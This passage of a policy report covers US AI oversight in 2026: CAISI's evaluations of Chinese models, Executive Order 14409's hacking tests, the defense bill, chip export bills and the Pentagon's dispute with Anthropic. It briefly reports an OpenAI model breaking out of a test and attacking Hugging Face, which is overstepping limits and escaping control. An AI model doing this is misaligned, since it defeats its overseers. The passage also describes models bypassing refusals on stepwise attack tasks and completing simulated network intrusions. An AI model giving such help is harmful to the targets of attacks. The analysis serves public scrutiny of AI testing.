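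GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance, and Opus 4.6, which scored 999, has a 76% chance.

The eight-month figure depends on CAISI's decision to weight the five areas equally. DeepSeek V4 was close to the leaders in mathematics and science but more than 30 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 in the last three rows of the table. Giving mathematics more weight would have shortened the lag. The hacking score, one of the weak ones, was partly an estimate because CAISI ran only some of the tasks.

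Even so, the test measures the lead that Amodei hoped to use partly for safety. In the spring of 2026, that lead was about eight months, not two years.

CAISI next evaluated GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it similar overall to an OpenAI model from December 2025, and similar in hacking to an Anthropic model from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by about six months overall but only four in hacking, the skill that most worried the White House.

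CAISI's test of GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most of 30 obviously malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that required building a working attack on a piece of software step by step, without saying that the purpose was malicious, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did. People who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so its safeguards only slow down users who don't know how to do this or won't make the effort.

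In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their results on 23 July, a week after the company released the model as a service and four days before its target date for releasing the weights. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage of an attack it completes. The most serious stage is running arbitrary code on the target machine.

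*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) scores Kimi K3 at 32% and GLM-5.2 at 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage for any of the 41 flaws, while the best models reached it for 20 on average.

The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to step 28.5, but Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could break into small, weakly defended business networks by itself if somebody gave it a way in. They added that real networks would be harder because the practice network had no defenders and no alarms.

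The American government has less influence over Z.ai and Moonshot than over other developers. It could warn people about Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights, but it couldn't expect Moonshot to make changes at its request.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a second testing system alongside CAISI's. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to build it. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, but section 3 doesn't mention CAISI.

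The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that decision after consulting the national cyber director and others. A developer that takes part would then go through three steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model it is developing is a covered frontier model.
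2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
3. It works with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in important systems such as power grids.

The order says "up to" 30 days, so a much shorter period would also comply. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90. The period comes before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release, so officials could see a model more than 30 days before the public release. But the order doesn't say what should happen if they find something alarming.

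The last clause of section 3 of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order therefore can't be the basis for a licensing system, but the government keeps its powers under other laws. Less than two weeks later, it used one of those powers, export controls, against two of Anthropic's models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

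The Congressional Research Service identified several weaknesses in the system. A major developer could decline to take part, the threshold could leave out models that matter, or 30 days could be too short to find the problems. Storing sensitive details about the most powerful models on government computers would also give foreign spies a reason to attack those computers. The order also provided no new money.

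The events of that summer exposed a further weakness. The order focuses on the release of models, and the benchmark measures only hacking. The OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face was still internal. A developer may ask the government to look at a model at that stage, but the 30-day access period is tied to a planned release.

### What the government stopped publishing

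On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. Gil (2026), in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relays the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI was to keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

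The pause was partial. NIST (2026) released the assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and the Kimi K3 results followed six days later. Both models are Chinese, but the institute's early reports, which it published with its British counterpart in late 2024, were about models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The public still learned something about American models in July, because CAISI used them for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report gives ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, against 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The government's measurement of how well Mythos, Anthropic's most worrying model, could hack was therefore available only in an appendix to a report on a Chinese model. Publishing the scores is also hard to reconcile with the security argument for the pause. CAISI shouldn't have released them if they were too dangerous to publish, and otherwise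 it could have published a report on Mythos.

In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but by early December that was no longer quite true. NIST was asking for comments on the centre's draft guidance on measuring "uplift", or how much AI helps people do something they couldn't otherwise do. The centre had also issued advice on preparing for incidents while training and testing models. This advice is useful, but it doesn't show how any particular model performed.

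The order's testing framework is even more secret. A White House official said the agencies had finished it by the 1 August deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). More than a month later, the White House still hadn't released it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had by then sued under the Freedom of Information Act for information about the framework. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported the group's concern that secret testing could hide corruption. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents. Cairncross's office sent the refusal in a letter, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses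 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models on them, and the scores would no longer be a reliable measure of the models' abilities. A list of attacks that models can carry out might also help criminals. But neither reason applies to the rules of the framework, such as who takes part, what the companies agree to and what officials do with a bad result. CAISI keeps the tasks in PortBench private but publishes the scores, which suggests a compromise.

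### Who the testers answer to

CAISI had a difficult year even before the White House took an interest in its staff. In April 2026 it got a new director, who lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

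Lutnick had meanwhile invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

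On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff. An informal arrangement is hard to oversee because Congress can't easily tell who gave an instruction.

By the end of the year Cairncross had a part in nearly every stage of testing. The NSA director had to consult him about which models were covered, the centre's senior staff were due to report to him, he had helped stop the public reports, and his office had withheld the documents about the framework. None of this shows that he changed a result, but few people outside the White House would be able to tell if he suppressed one.

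The critics quoted by ABC News worry that officials could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. There is some evidence that politics already affects what the centre measures. NIST's earlier evaluation of a Moonshot model included a "CCP alignment score", which compares how closely models' answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. It is reasonable for a government to want to know this, but nobody published a comparable score for deference to the American government.

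### Access without independence

Defenders of the testing channel can point to its survival. The office founded under Biden survived the end of his executive order, two changes of name and a change of the party in power. Its agreements with developers grew from two to five. It received versions of the most capable American models without their outer filters, and it continued to work with the British. Few other parts of Biden's AI policy did as well. Some people also think that being close to the president could bring the office more attention and money, which it needs.

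This is evidence that testing had backing from both parties, but not that it had legal authority, because the only binding part of the system ended in January 2025. The centre probably survived partly because it couldn't compel anyone. In 2026, OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, asked policymakers to strengthen the centre, and companies seldom ask for a stronger regulator unless they expect to work well with it.

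*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu of the Federation of American Scientists, criticizes the new system for letting the NSA director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide whether a model meets it. No outside expert checks the work, so nobody is well placed to catch a mistake. Liu also objects that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although these companies get early access to the most powerful models.

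Liu's first complaint goes slightly further than the text of the order. Three agencies build the benchmark, and the order explicitly gives the NSA director only the decision about the threshold. But it doesn't name anyone else to apply the threshold, so her reading is the natural one. A published framework might settle the matter, but there isn't one.

She proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term contracts. They have secure buildings and people who understand both AI and hacking, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

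The proposal is practical because the research centres already exist and have worked with the agencies involved. It would add some delay, which matters when the government has at most 30 days. It would make the assessments much more independent of the companies, but would add less independence from the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. An assessor who thought the NSA had missed something could say so in a classified meeting but not to the public.

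Congress could require the centre to publish a summary of each test after the model is released, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. It could also give the centre a permanent place in law, as the Great American AI Act draft would have done, so that an informal instruction from the White House would not be enough to move its staff or silence it.

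## AI provisions in the annual defense bill

If Congress ever gives the testing centre a permanent place in law, it will probably do so in the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Kraus (2026) wrote in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release had happened in this bill. That makes it the most reliable route through Congress for new AI law. So far, though, Congress has mostly used it to tell the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies how to manage their own AI.

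### How a provision gets in and out

A provision usually starts in the House or Senate Armed Services Committee. Each subcommittee's chair drafts part of the bill, the full committee's chair drafts the rest, and members propose amendments. Thornberry (2021), in *The National Defense Authorization Act*, put the number of amendments at 300 to 400 a year in the House committee, which he chaired from 2015 to 2019. Members and staff agree on the wording of most of them beforehand, so the committee debates only 40 or 50. The Senate committee generally does this work in closed session, according to the Congressional Research Service.

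Many AI measures fall under committees other than Armed Services. Chip export controls, for instance, belong to the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House and the Banking Committee in the Senate. The House Armed Services Committee typically won't take up an amendment on another committee's subject unless that committee's chair waives the right to review it in a letter. The Congressional Record (2022) contains one such letter from Maxine Waters, who then chaired the Financial Services Committee. She let the bill go ahead, reserved her committee's claim to the subject, and asked for seats in the final negotiations. Senate leaders seek chairs' consent less formally, but in either chamber a reluctant chair can hold up a measure without a vote.

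The next chance to amend the bill comes on the floor. House members filed 355 amendments to the bill for fiscal year 2016, and the Rules Committee allowed 135 of them to be considered. For fiscal year 2021, they filed 752 and the committee allowed 407. The House approves many of these in batches with little debate. In the Senate, a handful of amendments get their own votes, and others go into a manager's amendment, a package that the senators in charge of the bill put together.

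Negotiators from the two chambers then write a single text, traditionally in a formal conference committee, though they can also do it informally. For fiscal year 2025 they put the agreed text into an unrelated bill, which the House approved on 11 December 2024 and the Senate approved a week later without changes. Negotiators can leave out a measure that one chamber passed, even by a wide margin. The Congressional Research Service notes that an explanatory statement lists the omitted measures under the heading "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted". The statement doesn't have to identify who wanted them left out.

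This process helps a measure that most members support but few would spend floor time on. Its sponsors don't need 60 senators to end a separate debate on it, and members who dislike it can vote against it only by voting against the whole defense budget. Thornberry compared the act to a sturdy ox pulling a wagonload of other people's legislation. But opponents can also defeat a measure without a majority, by persuading a committee chair, a few negotiators or the president.

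### What the 2026 act asks for

President Trump signed the defense bill for fiscal year 2026 in December 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at CSET counted 37 AI-related sections in it. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), counts nearly two dozen, so the total depends on what counts as an AI provision.

Section 1535 is the provision closest to safety advocates' long-term worries. It requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to plan for advanced AI, including systems that approach or reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). The act doesn't define AGI, but according to Kraus, an earlier version described it as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence on most mental tasks.

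The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. It has to forecast how AI will develop, assess what adversaries are doing to reach AGI, and write a policy for evaluating advanced systems and reducing their risks. It also has to propose safeguards that keep people making the appropriate decisions. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and dissolves at the end of that year.

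This is a serious remit, but the act gives the committee no staff or budget of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months. It might therefore meet three or four times before the report is due. The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee but no duty to announce it, and Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of the committee by 30 June. They worry that its senior members will hand the work to subordinates who write a report and postpone the hard disagreements. They were encouraged that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had asked the Pentagon for a briefing in March. The topics he suggested were about competition with China.

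Section 1533, which is more practical, requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard way to assess the AI models the department uses. The assessments must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles, with closer scrutiny for riskier uses. The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon must finish assessing its major systems by January 2028, by which time AI companies will have released many new models.

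Congress did not set a minimum standard for passing. It also defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department, and excluded systems used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems might have only a few users. Some of the most alarming AI incidents of 2026 happened during internal testing, so the exclusion for research and testing looks worse now than it did when Congress passed the act.

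Kraus doubts that the Pentagon will apply the framework as cautiously as the text suggests. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Congress can demand briefings, but it can't easily make a department's officials take a test seriously.

The limits on investment in China have more force. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the defense act, lets the Treasury prohibit Americans from investing in certain AI, chip and supercomputing ventures linked to China and other countries of concern. Investors must notify the Treasury of some other deals. The Treasury can impose civil penalties on violators and make them sell their stakes. President Biden had ordered similar limits in 2023 under emergency powers,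 but a later president could have reversed that order alone. Congress gave the limits a firmer basis in statute and authorized $150 million a year for two years to run the program.

### Whom the provisions bind

A count of 37 sections doesn't show who has to do what. The summaries by ETO, Kraus, and Basumallik and colleagues, together with the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), describe 24 AI measures, excluding related subjects such as batteries and general software purchasing. The table sorts them by main effect, though a few could go in more than one row.

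| Main effect | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on private parties | 3 | Investment in China; security rules for AI contractors; a ban on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in Pentagon systems and contracts |
| Agency testing, security and oversight | 7 | The model assessment framework; notice to Congress of waivers for autonomous weapons; NSA guidance on protecting AI from theft |
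| Agency research and adoption | 11 | AI for vehicle maintenance; practice environments for staff; research institutes |
| Studies and planning | 3 | The AI Futures Steering Committee; a working group on the drone industry |

Of the three limits on private parties, only the investment law binds people who don't sell to the Pentagon, and it applies to investors. The security rules for contractors come closest to regulating AI developers. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write standards for companies that develop or host AI for it, covering dangers such as disloyal employees and tampering with training data. The Pentagon must weigh these standards against how much they would slow AI down. The standards could improve AI security by making models harder to steal or sabotage. None of the 24 measures requires a company to test a model for loss of control before releasing it, or to report an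 accident to the government.

The same act extended the Defense Production Act, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025). Biden had used that law to make developers report on their largest models. Congress therefore kept the power with the greatest domestic reach, but let the president decide whether to use it on AI.

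Defenders of this channel can fairly object that counting sections gives a maintenance pilot program the same weight as a major law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for the chip controls, became law as part of a defense bill. Basumallik and colleagues also cite the Nunn-Lugar program, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons of mass destruction. It began as a proposed amendment to the defense bill, and Congress later used the bill to expand it.

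Congress can also build on a small provision year after year, as it has done with autonomous weapons. The 2024 act required the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changed its policy on them. The 2025 act required annual reports on the weapons the Pentagon approved. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver of its review process, giving the reasons and the expected duration. Each step was modest, but Congress now knows much more than it would if advocates of oversight had waited for a single large law.

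The annual defense bill can therefore produce binding and sometimes very important law. But the 2026 act's restrictions on private companies and investors were mainly meant to keep American money and government systems away from China. The act called only for plans on loss of control. Those plans might still be worth the effort, because few powerful interests had a reason to ask for a Pentagon committee on AGI, and a small group of advocates could plausibly have been decisive in creating it. They would get much less credit for the investment limits, which had many other supporters.

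### What negotiators left out

Banks sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other arms-embargoed countries. In September 2025 Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, included it in his manager's amendment. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, was urging Republican senators to drop it. In October the Senate still passed its defense bill with the measure included, by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

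The House bill had no such provision, so negotiators had to decide whether the final bill would include it. Microsoft and Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported the measure. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*. On 20 November, Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that White House officials were also lobbying against it. Negotiators left it out, and neither chamber held a separate vote to reject it. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called the omission a major win for the company.

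The investment limits started from the same position but survived. The Senate's bill included them as the FIGHT China Act, sponsored by the Texas Republican John Cornyn, while the House's bill left them out. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, celebrated them as one of his committee's successes. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that a Senate majority matters less at this stage than whether the White House and a very large company object.

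H200 sales to China must not delay American orders, a condition that preserves part of the GAIN AI Act's purpose in a weaker form. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can drop that condition without Congress's approval.

Negotiators also left out the preemption of state AI laws, but safety advocates welcomed this omission. A group of technology companies had pushed for the measure with Sacks's support, even though the Senate had almost unanimously rejected a similar one earlier that year. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported fierce opposition from Democrats and from several Republican lawmakers and governors. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from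 NDAA*, credited a coalition that also included parents, unions and faith leaders.

When Scalise gave up on putting preemption in the bill, it still wasn't clear what the text would have been. If the negotiators had agreed on one, California's SB 53 could have lost much of its force just before it took effect. Advocates who rely on the defense bill to pass their own provisions also have to watch it every year for ones they oppose. Basumallik and colleagues warned that preemption could return in the bill for fiscal year 2027.

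### The three chip bills of 2026

The most important AI proposals for the 2027 act are about chips. Reporters have described their terms, though negotiators could still change them.

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also covers Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres.
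- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require companies to track the location of advanced AI chips abroad, or to monitor their inventories.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

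The first would change little at first, because BIS already refuses licences for Blackwell chips by default. It would mainly stop the administration from changing its mind, as it did over the H20 and the H200. That would fix a weakness in the chip controls, though possibly for only a year and a half, compared with two years in an earlier version of the ban.

The second bill resembles a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* that chips carry features revealing their location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods the bill would allow: inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chips. In one design for the signals, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because the signal has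 to travel both ways and can't go faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. This can't identify a building, but it could show that a chip registered in Dublin isn't in Shanghai.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm it. Nvidia later announced, on 30 November, that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt software that can track its processors for government audits.

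The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines, which were CSET's early focus. An earlier version would have banned ASML and similar companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators have softened that part to require American permission instead.

Both parties support the bills. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group that endorsed the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, lists Banks as the bill's lead sponsor and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, as co-lead, with two more senators from each party. w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* (2026) names the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, as the author of the House version. Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed all three bills. Rocco's statement for the group in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* bases its case on China's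 military and America's lead in AI, and doesn't mention accidents or loss of control.

The opposition has been well funded. At a hearing in June, Warren accused Nvidia of "lobbying hard" for permission to sell advanced chips to China and complained that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had refused to testify, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill the year before.

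*Tech* (2026), an item posted by Sen. Jim Banks's office, reported that the three bills were in the Senate's manager's amendment by July. But Democrats had just voted against starting debate on the defense bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. The bill stalled, along with the other legislation it carried, and the fiscal year it was meant to cover began in October without it. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported in November that lawmakers and advocates thought the chip measures were more likely to pass after news that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent.

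The Senate had referred the AI OVERWATCH Act to Scott's committee on 30 April, and Congress Docket's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an unofficial tracker, shows no further action on the bill. Scott first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, the day Huang testified before the committee, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Drawing partly on Bloomberg's reporting, Faisal wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott had signed off on adding all three bills to the defense act, that leaders in both chambers had already agreed, and that Scott's was the last approval needed.

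The other AI proposals got less attention. The drafts include reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, wider use of AI agents, and more competition among its AI suppliers. Both chambers also want a new policy on autonomous weapons. The House draft would require procedures that identify who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending an attack, and the Senate draft sets more detailed requirements. Like most of the 2026 act, these proposals would govern how the Pentagon uses AI.

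### Whether the president will sign

The White House fought the GAIN AI Act openly but had taken no public position on the three newer bills by mid-July. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution predicted that Trump would have to sign the defense bill with almost anything in it, because he wants its military spending and money for the Iran war. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%, though he expected concessions to the president. His estimate is an informed guess, and he has a stake in the result because his group wants stronger AI rules.

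West is probably right about a finished bill, though Trump did veto the defense act in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. The president has more influence while negotiators are still writing the bill, when he can often get a provision removed without a veto. In December 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics, Trump reportedly threatened a veto over provisions on military base names and collective bargaining, and negotiators removed them.

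Public opinion leans towards the bills. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) cites a Ronald Reagan Institute survey in which 57% of respondents supported strict limits on selling the most advanced American AI chips to China and 36% opposed them. In the same survey, 64% said chip trade policy should prioritize preventing a Chinese military advantage in advanced AI, while 24% preferred to let American firms sell their technology abroad.

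Congressional leaders had not released the final text by 4 December but were expected to do so within days. In remarks his office published on 6 December, Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the chip measures.

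## Security powers used against an AI developer

Anthropic had argued for export controls on chips for years, and it supplied AI models to the Pentagon. In 2026 officials used national-security powers against the company twice. In February the Pentagon called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it wouldn't drop two limits on how the military could use its models. In June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two newest models. Both cases are evidence about U, which in the earlier comparison stands for the harm that results when officials use security powers in ways advocates can't control.

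### The dispute over military use

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses its models and has no technical way to enforce the limits.

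In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance but gave up most of the others. Amodei told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that the people who wrote the surveillance laws hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

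Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to provide Anthropic's models without the limits. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

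Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Three days later, lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher noted that neither man had cited a legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026, *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*).

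### The case for and against the designation

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two laws. Congress passed the older one in the defense bill for fiscal year 2011, when it was worried about attacks on military computer systems through foreign suppliers. The newer one comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The older law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the newer one refers to "any person".

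Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that Anthropic wanted limits stricter than the law, that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and that the company had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

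The Pentagon had a reasonable concern, since an officer can't stop during a battle to check a contract. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that the military faces uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly wrote that the military needs full access to any Anthropic model in its sensitive systems, in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. This concern is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for its civilian business.

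The evidence for sabotage was thin. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon, it can't open, alter or shut down that copy. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." By April, according to news reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's new model for cybersecurity work.

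Federal agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, obeyed Trump's post within days. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defense. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

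The Pentagon's response also harmed AI safety. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was an ordinary safety measure, a maker's warning that its product wasn't ready for a dangerous job. The Pentagon treated the company's insistence on that limit as a security risk. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that such treatment would discourage professionals from debating catastrophic misuses of AI.

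### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and failed to meet the older law's requirements. That law requires the secretary to conclude that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and nothing in the record showed which alternatives the Pentagon had considered. She also wrote that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

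The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the 2018 law and in April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States had been fighting Iran since 28 February.

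On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

| Measure | Effect | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Hegseth's post | Military contractors stop all business with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful |
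| Designation under the older law | Anthropic can't supply the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under the 2018 law | The Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude for Pentagon work | D.C. Circuit upheld it |

The appeals court's ruling could affect other AI companies. At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Since every large AI model is somewhat unpredictable, a developer's eligibility for military work would then depend mostly on whether the secretary trusts it. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported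 Anthropic in the case, warns contractors of the resulting uncertainty.

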